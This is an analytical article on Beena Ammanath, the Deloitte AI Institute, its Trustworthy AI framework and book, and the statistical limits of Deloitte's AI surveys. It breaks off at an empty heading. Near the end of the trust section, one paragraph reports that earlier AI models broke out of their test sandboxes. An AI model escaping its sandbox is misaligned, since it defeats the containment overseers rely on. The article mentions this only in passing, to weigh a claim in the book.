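# Beena Ammanath, the Deloitte AI Institute and the book Trustworthy AI

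## Who Ammanath is, and how the institute and its framework began

Beena Ammanath is a computer scientist and business executive who heads the Deloitte AI Institute, the consulting firm's centre for research and publicity on artificial intelligence. Her book *Trustworthy AI*, published by Wiley in 2022, tells business leaders how to decide which ethical qualities an AI system needs and how to secure them. A company that uses AI takes on the risk that a model can discriminate against loan applicants, expose personal data, or lose accuracy as conditions change from those in its training data. AI governance usually means the roles, rules and checks by which an organisation decides what AI it uses and who is responsible for it. Ammanath writes about governance while working for a firm that advises companies on AI, surveys them about it and uses it in its own work.

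Deloitte sells audit, consulting, tax and advisory services, and in 2020 it had more than 312,000 people worldwide. It is a network of legally separate national firms that share a name, so when "Deloitte" does something, it is usually one of those firms acting.

### Career and posts

Ammanath spent about two decades in technology and data jobs at large companies before joining Deloitte. When Alameda County, California, admitted her to its hall of fame in 2018, she was global vice president of AI, data and innovation at Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The county listed General Electric, Bank of America, British Telecom and the online broker E-Trade among her earlier employers. The speakers' agency Champions Speakers, in *Beena Ammanath*, says she was a system architect at British Telecom in 1997, worked in business intelligence at E-Trade from 2001 and in data science at General Electric from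 2013, and joined Hewlett Packard Enterprise in 2017. The order is plausible, but the agency is not a careful source. It says she founded the non-profit Humans For AI in 2020, two years after Alameda County had described her as the group's founder and chief executive.

Judging by this record, Ammanath is a practitioner rather than an academic ethicist or a researcher at an AI laboratory. She ran data work in companies that apply AI, a background that fits the audience she later wrote for.

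Humans For AI works to bring more women and minorities into the field. Part of Ammanath's case, made in Deloitte's *Benna Ammanath* (the misspelling is Deloitte's), is that a field which leaves out half of its "intellectual capital" loses input it needs to do good work. Deloitte adds a World Economic Forum figure that women hold 26% of data and AI positions.

Deloitte did not announce the institute until June 2020, so the same profile cannot be quite right that Ammanath joined the firm in 2019 as the institute's executive director. According to Champions Speakers, she was first Technology Trust Ethics Leader, and the institute role followed in 2020. Her publisher still used the ethics title in 2023, so she probably started in that post and then held both.

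In 2026 Deloitte has two profiles of Ammanath online, both titled *Beena Ammanath*. In the newer one, Deloitte lists her as the leader of the global institute; the Deloitte AI Academy, which trains people in AI; and Deloitte's AI Incubator, which works on business applications. In the older one, which mentions only the first of her books, she also "leads Trustworthy Tech Ethics at Deloitte". Deloitte leaves that role out of the newer profile and doesn't explain the difference in either.

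The second book, *Zero Latency Leadership*, came out on 25 July 2023. It covers how leaders should make quick decisions about new technologies in general, not only AI, what they can learn from earlier technologies, and how much technical literacy they need. The distributor's page, Simon & Schuster's *Zero Latency Leadership*, gives its length as 186 pages. In *Tech Activist and Author Shares Her Vision of the Future of Leadership* (2023), the publisher, Forbes Books, advertises a "fee-based publishing model" with services to promote the author's expertise. A publisher using this model earns money from fees as well as sales, so its acceptance of a book is weaker evidence of merit than acceptance by a publisher that relies on sales.

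### The institute

Deloitte (2020) announced the institute from New York on 24 June 2020, as a center for AI "research, eminence and applied innovation across industries". It was to be a network in which academics, start-ups, investors and industry figures would contribute ideas, and Deloitte would add what its consultants knew about putting AI to work. Nitin Mittal, who co-led Deloitte's AI business, said the research was meant to help clients lead in the "Age of With", Deloitte's phrase for a time when people work side by side with machines. Ammanath described a more modest purpose to the journalist Michael Vizard, who reported their conversation six days after the launch in *Deloitte Opens AI Institute* (2020). She said that companies were still experimenting, that there was not yet "a fixed playbook", and that the institute would spread good practice and help companies find the uses of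 AI that would pay off most.

In consulting, "eminence" means the public standing of a firm's people as authorities on a subject. Firms build it deliberately because clients cannot inspect advice before buying it, and Deloitte had been doing so for years. PR News' *Deloitte Rebrands Around Executive Eminence* describes a 2008 programme in which Deloitte and a public relations agency, MWW Group, set up a speakers' bureau, ran a survey on openness in management and placed articles by Deloitte executives in magazines such as Forbes. They used an "eminence builder" filter to screen each activity for its return on investment. The programme aimed to attract recruits and clients, and the team credited the executives' speeches with helping to win two multimillion-dollar contracts.

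The team made ethics and transparency one of its speaking themes because the agency's research had found that clients chose a firm on experience, ethics and integrity. This was twelve years before the institute began, and the theme had nothing to do with AI. The episode is good evidence of what "ethics" means at Deloitte, but poor evidence of why Deloitte took up AI ethics in 2020.

This use of "eminence" has lasted. Hill & Knowlton, another agency, describes in *Building eminence for Deloitte's leaders* 18 years of work to make Deloitte known for consulting as well as accounting, through press coverage, events and awards. In a Deloitte job advertisement on GI Jobs, the stated goal of one publishing programme is "to build eminence and reputation" with chief marketing officers.

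William Eggers, who directed Deloitte's research on the public sector, told an interviewer for Source Global Research's *Does your organisation need more gurus?* that Deloitte owns the rights to the studies and books he had written since joining. He thought this gave him and the firm a strong reason to stay together. Ammanath's terms may differ.

Deloitte named publicity as one of the institute's aims from the first day. A finding that companies need help with AI serves that aim as well as the research, though this doesn't make the research wrong.

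In the launch announcement, Deloitte was just as open about its plans to sell services related to AI ethics. It said that the institute would work with ethicists and other organisations "to raise awareness and provide services". Irfan Saif, the other co-leader of Deloitte's AI business and a partner in its risk practice, argued for ethical safeguards on business grounds, saying that they protect a company's "reputation and future performance".

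The institute spread quickly. By the end of October 2020, according to Consultancy.asia's *Deloitte brings its Artificial Intelligence Institute to China* (2020), Deloitte had added branches in China, the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada, with Ammanath leading the whole institute. National firms then held their own launches, and the dates did not always match the global count. Deloitte Canada (2021) formally opened its branch on 3 March 2021 with a talk by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. It described its work as "research, eminence and adoption", keeping "eminence" from the institute's original formula but replacing innovation with "adoption". The Canadian firm already listed Australia as a sister institute, four months before the Australian launch.

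Trade press coverage of the Canadian launch was mixed. Consulting.ca's *Deloitte launches AI institute in Canada* (2021) said years of hype had left companies wondering whether consultancies were selling them "a bill of goods", but acknowledged that the institute might help clients see which uses of AI would be worth the cost.

The Australian branch followed in Melbourne in July 2021, led by the consulting partner Kellie Nuttall. In *Advancing AI for public good* (2021), Deloitte Australia said it would study how to build ethics and transparency into AI and wanted to connect the world's AI specialists to its clients.

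Deloitte (2021) announced the Deloitte Artificial Intelligence Institute for Government in Washington on 16 March 2021, calling it the "public sector arm" of the original Deloitte AI Institute. Ed Van Buren, a consulting partner, became its executive director. In its first year, the institute planned to conduct research, offer scholarships to students from under-represented groups, and develop products at a laboratory in Austin, Texas, that Deloitte described as an "innovation hub and storefront". Deloitte's *Edward Van Buren* still lists him as executive director, and also as leader of AI growth for the firm's government business.

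### The framework

Deloitte's framework, a list of six qualities that an AI system should have, is older than the institute. Saif already cited it at the institute's launch in June 2020. The earliest dated text to set it out appears to be Saif and Ammanath's article "'Trustworthy AI' is a framework to help manage unique risk", published in MIT Technology Review on 25 March 2020.

The article was an advertisement. In MIT Technology Review's *Custom content*, a list of such pieces, it is labeled "Sponsored" and credited as "Provided by The Deloitte AI Institute". Under the magazine's advertising policy, editorial staff take no part in sponsored material. Sponsors either hire the magazine's advertising team to produce it or produce it themselves, and the publisher approves the subject. According to the magazine's *About Views from the Marketplace*, advertisers and selected partners pay for sponsored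 content, so Deloitte paid for the placement. Deloitte very likely supplied the text as well, since the magazine credits pieces by its own commercial team as "produced in association with" a sponsor.

The institute appears in the credit line three months before Deloitte announced it. Either Deloitte was already using the name or the magazine changed the credit later.

Besides the article, Deloitte paid for a session on the same day, at which Saif presented "a framework to articulate trust" with Elizabeth Bramson-Boudreau, the magazine's chief executive and publisher. The magazine lists the session as *Trust* (2020), by Saif and Bramson-Boudreau. Readers who see the framework credited to MIT Technology Review could easily mistake it for journalism or university research. According to MIT Technology Review, sponsored pieces are reviewed and edited, but the magazine's editorial staff had no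 part in this one. The catalogue entry in We Count's *"Trustworthy AI" Is a Framework to Help Manage Unique Risk* correctly credits the article to the Deloitte AI Institute.

It is harder to establish how Deloitte arrived at the six qualities, because the only accounts are its own. Deloitte's *Trustworthy AI* says that the firm interviewed data scientists, mathematicians and specialists in risk, ethics and economics around the world. In a different but compatible account, Deloitte says that it developed the framework "over the past decade" from practical experience and the leading practices of several industries.

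The six qualities, most of them pairs, come to this:

- Fair and impartial: the system does not put people at a disadvantage through bias in its data or its design.
- Robust and reliable: the system keeps giving consistent and correct results when it meets new data or harder conditions.
- Respectful of privacy: the system uses personal data only for purposes that people know about and have agreed to.
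- Safe and secure: the organisation protects the system against attacks and other dangers that could cause physical or digital harm.
- Responsible and accountable: it is clear which people answer for what the system does.
- Transparent and explainable: the people concerned can find out how the system uses their data and how it reaches its decisions.

A rival would dispute little in this list. Deloitte itself compares it with the one in the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body. The two overlap almost completely, as NIST's list also includes validity and reliability, safety, security, accountability, transparency, explainability, privacy and fairness.

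On 26 August, Deloitte (2020) issued a separate press release about the framework, now presented as the institute's work, and explained what each quality would require of a company. Some of the explanations are more definite than others. On fairness, Deloitte tells companies to "determine what constitutes fairness" and then to look for bias in their algorithms and data. This leaves clients to define fairness, which is the hard part because people disagree about what a fair lending or hiring decision is. On accountability, Deloitte mostly asks questions, such as whether responsibility for the system lies with the developer, the tester, the product manager, or the chief executive who might have to testify before a government body. A company has to write the answer into its own policies.

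Reliability comes closest to a measurable standard. Deloitte asks that an AI system be at least as dependable as the staff and older technology it supports. A bank could test that by comparing a model's error rate with that of the loan officers who did the job before. But Deloitte also tells companies to ensure that their algorithms produce the expected results "for each new data set", and nobody can promise this of a system that learns from examples. Such systems are weakest on out-of-distribution input, meaning data unlike what they were trained on. They also suffer from model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes. A company can watch for both problems, so Deloitte's heading for the item, "monitoring for reliability", is a more realistic demand.

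In the release, Deloitte also argued that a company following the framework could expect more trust in its brand, which would bring new customers, help it keep staff and lower its legal costs. Deloitte offered no measurements to support this. It also said it applied the principles to itself, through a training programme called Tech Savvy and by "incorporating ethical AI into project review processes", a claim that is easier to check against later events than the others in the release.

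Saif called the framework "a common language", a fair description because it gives a board, a lawyer and an engineer the same six headings to talk under. It sets no thresholds for a system to pass or fail, and it does not rank the six qualities for a company that cannot pursue them all equally. Ammanath took up the question of how much of each quality a particular system needs in the book.

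## The book's advice and its invented company

In *Trustworthy AI*, Ammanath argues mostly by reasoning and example. She borrows definitions from standards bodies and government offices and illustrates the problems with BAM Inc., a fictional manufacturer with about $4 billion in yearly business. An invented case can show how a failure might happen, and managers may recognise their own company in it, but because the author decides the outcome, it is not evidence of how often such failures happen or whether the advice prevents them.

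Independent reviews of the book are hard to find. getAbstract, a company that sells summaries of business books, gives it an editorial rating of 8 and recommends it to general readers because Ammanath avoids jargon. Its opinion covers how readable and practical the book is, but not whether companies that follow the advice do any better.

Ammanath covers the six qualities in Deloitte's framework in nine chapters. Fairness, reliability and privacy get one each. The other three qualities are pairs (transparent and explainable, safe and secure, responsible and accountable), and she gives each half of a pair its own chapter. The nine chapters fill 152 pages, and the chapter on putting the qualities into practice fills 12, based on the page numbers listed by the German bookseller Lehmanns.

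Ammanath's own summary of the book shows that its distinctions are useful. Transparency means that people know when they are dealing with a machine, for instance when they phone a business. A system is explainable if someone without a PhD can understand how it works. Security keeps criminals out, whereas safety concerns the physical, financial or emotional harm that a system can do without an attacker. Accountability falls on people because nobody can punish an equation. Responsibility concerns whether to release the system at all, and Ammanath says that sometimes it should not be released.

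### One detector, two uses

Ammanath's main thesis is that no single set of rules can fit every use of AI. Her example is a system that recognises people whether they are walking or running, short or tall, masked or not. One company uses it in a self-driving car to avoid pedestrians, and another uses it at a stadium to count visitors to the concession stands.

Whether 99.9% accuracy is good enough depends on what the detector is for. Suppose the detector is right about 99.9% of people, and 10,000 people pass it in each place. It would make 10 mistakes at each. Ten miscounts at the stadium are too few to change how much food the caterer orders, but on the road the car would fail to detect 10 pedestrians.

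A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which types of error a system makes. A car that brakes for a person who isn't there may cause a minor collision, but one that fails to detect a person can kill them. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the government framework that Deloitte compares with its own, recommends considering false positive and false negative rates when measuring accuracy.

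Ammanath's argument counts against one rule for all AI, but it is compatible with very strict rules for a particular use. For example, a regulator could set a maximum miss rate for pedestrian detectors and leave stadium counters alone.

### Robust and reliable systems

The book's third chapter, *Robust and Reliable*, opens at BAM Inc., where customers are returning parts made at two plants in Vietnam. Mariam, who has to find the cause, has already looked into the local processes, staff and management. She then realises that the trouble began when the company introduced an AI system to calibrate one type of high-precision grinding machine. The same system runs on identical machines in Germany and North America, and the parts from those plants are fine. The case suits the chapter because a company that had seen the system work in Germany would have had good reason to expect it to work in Vietnam.

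Ammanath then describes the general problem that training data only stand in for the real world. Developers train a model on one dataset and test it on another, and if the results agree, they expect it to work in use. Ammanath (2022) uses the AI researcher Andrew Ng's phrase "proof-of-concept-to-production gap" for cases where it doesn't.

Ammanath says a robust system should have nearly the same error rate in training, testing and operation. This tests consistency, so a model that was wrong 30% of the time in all three settings would pass. In a brittle system, the opposite of a robust one, a small change in the surroundings causes a large change in accuracy. A model that recognises aeroplanes in ordinary photographs may fail to recognise one that is pink, missing a wing or photographed at dusk.

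Ammanath takes her definition of robustness from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It requires steady performance "under any circumstances". No system could meet that, and she says that all AI models are brittle to some degree. NIST quotes a different ISO text with the words "under a variety of circumstances". The weaker wording is more useful because a company can list the circumstances and test for them.

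Model drift affects some systems more than others. A chatbot is vulnerable to it because slang and speech patterns change, while a chess program is fairly safe because the rules of chess stay the same.

Ammanath's best example concerns out-of-distribution input. A delivery robot has learned to recognise pavements, roads, crossings, kerbs and pedestrians, but its training data had no railway tracks. When it meets some, it classifies them with high confidence as a new kind of footpath and follows them because they offer a shorter route. If no train comes, the robot records the route as a good one and may look for more tracks. Its operators see an early delivery and have no reason to suspect a problem, so good average performance can hide a rare and disastrous error.

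Ammanath recommends eight practices, and the first two apply during development. While a model is in training, she says, the company should choose benchmarks for reliability, such as how well people do the same task. Her reason is that deep learning models "attempt to mimic human cognition", which fits badly with her insistence in the first chapter that AI does not think. A better reason for the human benchmark is that people would usually do the job if the system didn't.

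The second practice is to audit the data with the help of IT leaders, lawyers and ethicists. Ammanath takes her criteria from the US Government Accountability Office: whether the data measure the right thing, how complete they are, and whether they match the world they came from. Synthetic data, meaning artificial records that resemble real ones, can fill gaps or replace information too sensitive to use.

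Once the system is running, the company should record every output that differs from what it expected. It should note how long the model ran before going wrong, how its performance declined and which errors recurred. To detect drift, operators compare live inputs and outputs with a fixed reference set. If a lender's applicants had an average age of 45 in the reference set and now average 28, the lender knows that the model is scoring people unlike those it was trained on, years before it can find out whether they repay. At BAM, the equivalent check would compare readings from the Vietnamese machines with the system's training data.

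Another practice is to have the model produce an uncertainty estimate with each output, so that a person can step in when uncertainty is high. This would not have stopped the delivery robot, which assigned high confidence to its footpath. Ammanath points out that models can classify unfamiliar inputs with high confidence, so a company would need to test the uncertainty estimates on such inputs before relying on them.

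She also tells companies to set thresholds for acceptable performance in advance, and to track data versions so an auditor can reproduce the model. A model that falls below a threshold needs attention, and perhaps retraining. She calls this "continuous learning", which is confusing because the term usually refers to a model that keeps training on new data.

Ammanath's most concrete advice is her seventh practice, repeated testing. High-risk models that change often might need daily checks, with a person verifying the outputs. Less important models that change slowly can go longer between checks, and software can do some of the checking. A company could schedule these checks immediately, but it would still have to decide which models are high-risk and what score counts as a pass.

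The last practice is to explore other designs, and Ammanath's example is the "Lipschitz constrained" model. Such a model satisfies

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

where x and y are two inputs, f(x) and f(y) are the model's outputs for them, the double bars measure distance, and L is a fixed number. The output can never move more than L times as far as the input. Take a lender's model with L = 2 that scores applicants from 0 to 1 and approves anyone above 0.5. If an applicant's data shift by 0.01, the score shifts by at most 0.02. An applicant who scores 0.55 is certain to keep the approval unless the data shift by at least 0.025, because 2 × 0.025 = 0.05. This protects against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake.

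A score of 0.55 can satisfy the bound and still be wrong. A model that gives every applicant the same score satisfies it with L = 0 but is useless. The bound also doesn't help with large changes, because if the data shift by 10, it allows the score to move by 20, far more than the whole scale. It could even make the delivery robot perform worse, since a low L forces the model to give similar outputs for tracks and footpaths if they look alike in the robot's data.

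### Two more cases at BAM

At the start of *Safe*, the seventh chapter, BAM's data scientists are pleased with a new system that makes a machine work very fast. Juan, the chief data scientist, asks whether speed is the only goal. His deputy says speed is what the system is for. Juan asks whether the utility function, the formula that defines what the system maximises, covers anything else, and the deputy can't see why it would. Juan concludes that the system needs more testing.

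The engineering department had asked the data scientists for speed, and they had delivered it. A system that maximises parts per hour does not account for injuries to workers' hands or wear on tools unless somebody includes them in the formula. Testing throughput further would never reveal this omission, because throughput is the only thing going well.

The case in the tenth chapter, *Responsible*, takes place before anyone has built anything. Elsa, the chief operations officer, wanders into the data science lab while everyone is at lunch and reads a list of ideas on the whiteboard. They include a chatbot for vendors, automatic reports and a recognition system to watch the factory floor for safety problems. The last is a "customer personality assessment from internet scrape", which would draw on search engines and social media. Elsa is fairly sure it conflicts with the company's values and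 goes to find the team.

Better engineering would not resolve Elsa's objection, since a more accurate profile would be more intrusive. But she worries about only one item on the list. The factory-floor system doesn't trouble her, though it would put BAM's own employees under observation and also raises questions of privacy and consent.

BAM is lucky to have executives who notice problems. Elsa finds the profiling plan by chance, and Juan has seen the mistake with speed before. In *Fair and Impartial*, the operations chief happens to remark that a hiring tool has picked almost only men. A company without such people needs a procedure to catch the same problems.

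### From qualities to practice

Ammanath sets out a procedure in the eleventh chapter, *Trustworthy AI in Practice*. The first step is to identify which dimensions of trust are relevant to a particular use. Reliability and safety would rank high and privacy low for BAM's grinding machines, while privacy would rank near the top for the customer profiles. The second step is to build trust through people, processes and technologies. She writes of "three broad steps", but the contents list at O'Reilly, an online library that carries the book, labels only two. The next heading, "Guidelines for Action on Trustworthy AI", may be the third.

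Deloitte's *Trustworthy AI in practice*, a web page with nearly the same title, gives more detail on people, processes and technology. On people, Deloitte advises companies to define who has a stake in an AI system's results and what part they play, teach the workforce about AI governance, and train certain staff for specific roles. The processes begin with leaders meeting to agree on what the AI is for. The company then identifies the risks, looks for gaps in its controls, and validates the model by testing it, reviewing its documentation and monitoring it in use. On technology, Deloitte recommends software that examines other AI systems, especially "black box" models whose workings are hard to explain.

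Deloitte also applies the idea to corporate boards, on a page that ends with an offer of its services. The example is much like the stadium and the car. If AI highlights key terms in a contract and an accountant still reads the whole document, the audit committee may not need to do much. If the AI authorises payments, the committee should understand what the AI can approve and how managers check it.

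BAM could use this procedure to catch some of its problems earlier. If Elsa's company had been required to identify the relevant dimensions before an idea reached the whiteboard, someone would have had to list privacy for the profiling plan. But the procedure depends on the judgment of the people using it. Juan's deputy might well have listed reliability for the new system and gone back to measuring speed.

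### Conflicts between the qualities

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) came out in April 2019, nearly a year before the earliest dated text of Deloitte's framework. An expert group set up by the Commission published them after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. The group said trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. Informa Connect, a conference and training business, lists the group's seven requirements, which roughly match Ammanath's chapters and NIST's characteristics as follows.

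| Ammanath's chapter | EU requirement | NIST characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Fair and impartial | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Robust and reliable | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable |
| Transparent | Transparency | Accountable and transparent |
| Explainable | Transparency | Explainable and interpretable |
| Secure | Technical robustness and safety | Secure and resilient |
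| Safe | Technical robustness and safety | Safe |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Accountable | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |
| Responsible | Environmental and societal well-being (in part) | No separate item |
| No separate chapter | Human agency and oversight | No separate item |

Human oversight is the clearest difference between Ammanath's nine qualities and the European group's requirements. Ammanath says that people are always involved, but none of her nine qualities would require a company to ask who can stop the system. The European group also makes the environment a separate requirement.

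A company must sometimes give up some of one quality to get more of another. Removing personal details from a small dataset protects privacy but can make a model less accurate, and a model that is easy to explain may predict less well. Ammanath's chapters include sections on trade-offs in fairness and on "The Friction Between AI Power and Privacy". In her last chapter, *Looking Forward*, she says that people disagree as much as they agree about which qualities are most essential, and that the answer depends on how the AI is used.

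That is true, but two managers could apply her procedure to the same hiring tool, one putting fairness first and the other accuracy, and both could say they had followed the book. They would also struggle to decide when they had done enough. In Chartable's *Defining trustworthy AI*, the notes to a podcast interview with Ammanath, the host asks who gets to define trustworthiness. Under Ammanath's procedure it is mostly the company, which also profits from the system, while the job applicant has no say.

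NIST doesn't resolve the conflicts either. It says the choice depends on "the values at play" and leaves exact thresholds to human judgment. But it does set some priorities. A system must be valid and reliable before it can be trustworthy, and risks of serious injury or death need the most urgent attention. NIST is now revising the framework.

The European group goes a little further, asking companies to acknowledge each trade-off, assess the risk to ethical principles and document the decision. According to cep's policy brief *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, the group wants "reasoned reflection" to settle such conflicts but does not allow anyone to balance human dignity against other rights. This still leaves plenty of room for argument, but an outsider could at least read the company's reasons and object to them. Before deployment, Ammanath's readers could likewise write down their thresholds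 and the name of whoever may change them.

### Trust and control

Ammanath opens her introduction by claiming that trust is the most significant factor in our future with AI. In the last chapter, she compares it to the confidence that a car will stop when the driver presses the brakes. Many philosophers would call this reliance rather than trust, because trust in a person usually also involves a belief about that person's intentions.

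In *Trust and AI*, Singh and Mayer base trustworthiness on ability, benevolence and integrity. They argue that a lack of prejudice is only neutral and falls short of benevolence, the wish to benefit the person who trusts. By that standard, the nine qualities are incomplete. BAM's personality profiler could be accurate, secure and equally intrusive towards everyone, and customers would still have good reason not to trust it, because it would serve BAM's interests rather than theirs. Ammanath's chapter on responsibility comes closest to addressing this, but there too the company judges its own intentions.

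It is also easy to confuse winning trust with deserving it. In *Transparent*, the manager of BAM's plant in Wichita receives a new monitoring system with only a three-page memo to explain it. Some of the system's warnings are impressively accurate, but others are plainly wrong. When it predicts that a machine will fail within hours, the manager ignores the warning. Ammanath presents this as a problem of transparency, and a better memo might have changed the manager's mind. But he had good evidence that the system made mistakes, and an explanation that raised his trust without reducing the false alarms would have left him worse informed.

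The weakest claim in these chapters is Ammanath's statement in *Safe* that AI systems "can only do what designers and operators permit them to do". Her own examples make this hard to accept. Nobody designed the delivery robot to follow railway tracks, and in her first chapter she describes a 2011 experiment in which a neural network formed a category for cat faces without any human labels.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, describes a new Anthropic model as breaking out of its sandbox, a closed-off test environment, less than before, which implies that earlier models did so. Ammanath's claim could still hold if "permit" covers anything that operators fail to prevent, including a way out of the sandbox, but then a manager couldn't use it to predict what a system might do. Her next sentence, that AI safety is "a human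 charge", is sounder, and it gives Juan's team much more to check than speed.

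## What the institute's surveys asked and found

The institute studies companies mostly by surveying executives, and these surveys are its best-known research. The main series, *State of AI in the Enterprise*, had been running for seven years when Deloitte (2026) announced the latest edition in January 2026, so it is older than the institute that now publishes it.

Deloitte surveyed 3,235 people in 24 countries in August and September 2025 for *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026). Respondents ranged from directors to board members, and half worked in IT. They included 1,200 people in the United States, 220 in the United Kingdom and five in Oman. Ammanath is one of the first four authors listed, all Deloitte executives.

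Respondents had to work for an organisation that used at least one AI system every day. They also had to influence or make decisions about their organisation's AI strategy and investments, or manage its AI systems. Deloitte doesn't say how it found respondents, how many people declined, or whether it weighted the answers. The country totals are all multiples of five, which suggests it set a target number for each country and stopped recruiting when it reached that number. Deloitte also interviewed 15 executives and AI leaders at large organisations.

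### Governance, agents and risks

The survey asked the leaders how ready their organisations were to adopt AI broadly, and 30% called them highly prepared on risk and governance. The share was higher for technical infrastructure (43%), strategy (42%) and data management (40%), and lower for talent (20%).

Deloitte most heavily promotes its result on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. Under the heading "AI agents are scaling faster than the guardrails", it reports that only 21% of companies said they had a mature model for governing agents, while 74% expected to use them at least moderately within two years.

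However, the 74% is a forecast of use, while the 21% is the share of companies that already had mature governance when surveyed. A similar share, 23%, were already using agents at least moderately. These may not be the same companies, so there could still be a serious gap. But Deloitte published no forecast for governance to compare with its forecast for use, so the heading is a reasonable worry rather than a finding. The answers are also more than a year old by December 2026, which is a long time for this technology.

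The risk leaders named most often was data privacy and security, at 73%. Legal, intellectual property and regulatory compliance followed at 50%, then governance and oversight at 46%, model quality and explainability also at 46%, and effects on the workforce at 30%. Leaders could choose more than one risk.

None of the options in Deloitte's chart of the answers mentions discrimination or physical injury. Fairness and safety are both in Deloitte's framework, but a leader worried about a biased hiring tool had no obvious option to choose. The ranking shows fairly well which of five business risks worry executives most, but it is a poor guide to which of the framework's qualities they neglect.

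### How far to trust the 21%

The usual formula for sampling error, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people asked. With p = 0.21 and n = 3,235, it comes to about 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. If Deloitte had picked its respondents at random from everyone who qualified, the true figure would probably lie between 19.6% and 22.4%.

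Deloitte's own wording makes a bigger difference than that. In the full report, 21% is the share of all surveyed companies that have mature governance. In the press release, Deloitte writes "only 21% of those companies", meaning the ones that plan to deploy agents. Those companies make up 74% of the total, so the release's wording would lower the share of all surveyed companies to about 16%, a drop of more than five points. The full report is more likely to be right, but it doesn't print the survey question.

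The choice of sample matters even more. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, so Deloitte's entry rule would exclude about three quarters of US businesses. The businesses surveyed are also unlikely to be typical AI users, since a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements would rarely have a director of AI strategy. Deloitte counts leaders but writes about "companies", and it doesn't say whether two leaders could come from the same one.

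Deloitte publishes its entry rules and the number of respondents in each country. It says openly that it wanted a view of organisations "on the leading edge of AI", so the 21% is not a figure for business in general.

Self-assessment is the hardest problem to correct. Deloitte doesn't define "mature", so one leader may mean a written policy and another software that can halt an agent. Many respondents also help to run the AI work they are grading. If a quarter of those who claimed mature governance were wrong, the true figure would be about 16%, and a larger random sample wouldn't correct the error. Some managers may also understate their readiness to justify a bigger budget.

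Some leaders don't know enough to answer questions about their organisation's AI governance. In interviews for the 2026 edition, Deloitte heard of AI models that had gone into use without formal oversight. One AI leader discovered that the organisation had no clear inventory of the tools and models it was running, and might have sincerely reported good governance a week earlier.

Rank also affects the answers. In the last of the institute's 2024 surveys, published as Deloitte's *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025), 21% of C-suite executives said that generative AI was already transforming their organisation, compared with 8% of the leaders below them. The overall figure therefore depends on the mix of ranks in the sample. At those rates, it would be 17% if 70% of the sample came from the C-suite, and 13% if 40% did. The C-suite executives also worried less about risk management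 and governance than the other leaders did.

The surveys can show how leaders at AI-using firms, many of which are probably large, describe their own organisations. This helps readers learn what those leaders worry about and what they plan to buy. The surveys can't show whether the firms' controls work, or whether companies that follow Deloitte's framework do less harm. Finding out would require comparing incident records or independent test results at companies that follow the framework and companies that don't.

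### Comparing the years

The surveys look like a continuous record, but Deloitte changed the countries, the questions and the technology in question along the way.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Countries | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI, third edition | October to December 2019 | 2,737 | 9 | AI |
| Generative AI series, first wave | October to December 2023 | More than 2,800 | 16 | Generative AI |
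| Generative AI series, fourth wave | July to September 2024 | 2,773 | 14 | Generative AI |
| State of AI, 2026 edition | August to September 2025 | 3,235 | 24 | AI, including agents and robots |

The institute and Deloitte's Center for Technology, Media & Telecommunications jointly produced the 2020 edition, *Thriving in the era of pervasive AI*. The fieldwork ended about six months before Deloitte announced the institute, and two of the three authors worked for the other centre. Ammanath (2020), in *Putting AI to Work in the Enterprise*, called it simply a survey by the institute. Deloitte describes it as a "blind survey", which normally means that respondents don't know who is paying for it and so have less reason to try to please the sponsor.

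Deloitte's main point about risk in 2020 was a "preparedness gap". On cybersecurity, for example, 62% of respondents had major or extreme concerns, while 39% felt fully prepared. Deloitte compared the two highest levels of concern with only the highest level of preparation. The gap looks smaller if the lower level of preparation is included. According to an endnote, another four in ten felt "somewhat prepared" for each risk, so about eight in ten felt at least partly ready.

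The 2020 edition has better evidence on what companies were doing. About a third kept a formal inventory of their AI systems, and roughly four in ten tested and audited them internally. The most experienced adopters were only slightly more likely to keep an inventory (35%) than beginners (32%). These figures are self-reported, but an auditor could check whether an inventory exists. Deloitte did not publish the same figures in 2026, when its interviews suggested that missing inventories were still a problem. The surveys therefore don't show whether this basic control has become more common.

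Journalists sometimes reported the results too broadly. Everyone surveyed worked for a company that had adopted AI, and 95% of them had concerns about ethical risks in their AI projects, according to the announcement in SalesTechStar's *Deloitte Survey*. Security Magazine applied the figure to businesses in general in its headline, *95% of businesses concerned about ethical risks of artificial intelligence initiatives*.

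In late 2023 Deloitte switched to a series of quarterly surveys on generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. The institute published the series with research leaders from two other Deloitte centres. Middle Georgia CEO's *New Deloitte survey finds expectations gen AI remain high* (2024) gives the size of the first wave, in which every respondent's organisation was already testing or using the technology. Deloitte's report on that wave, *Now decides next*, lists governance, risk and talent as the areas where companies were least ready.

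The comparison between the first and fourth waves is the most careful in the series. Respondents had to be AI users, and Deloitte dropped countries that did not appear in both waves. The share of respondents who cited worries about complying with regulations as a top barrier rose from 28% to 38%, and the share who cited difficulty managing risks rose from 26% to 32%. Both changes are too large to be sampling error. Even so, Deloitte reported that preparedness on risk and governance had not improved over the year.

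In the 2026 edition, that preparedness rose six points to 30%. Ten of the 24 countries were new, and Deloitte doesn't say whether it left them out of the comparison. But they supplied only 405 respondents, too few to explain the rise. If the other 2,830 had stayed at 24%, about 72% of respondents in the new countries would have had to call themselves highly prepared for the overall figure to reach 30%.

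A change in the question is a more plausible explanation. The earlier figures measured readiness for generative AI, but in 2025 Deloitte asked about AI tools in general. The head of AI strategy at a large European bank told Deloitte that companies had built their governance for older kinds of AI and that language models had upended it. Leaders with that experience could truthfully rate themselves higher on the broader question without having improved anything. Some of the six-point rise may be real progress, but the survey can't show how much.

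### The surveys on ethics and trust

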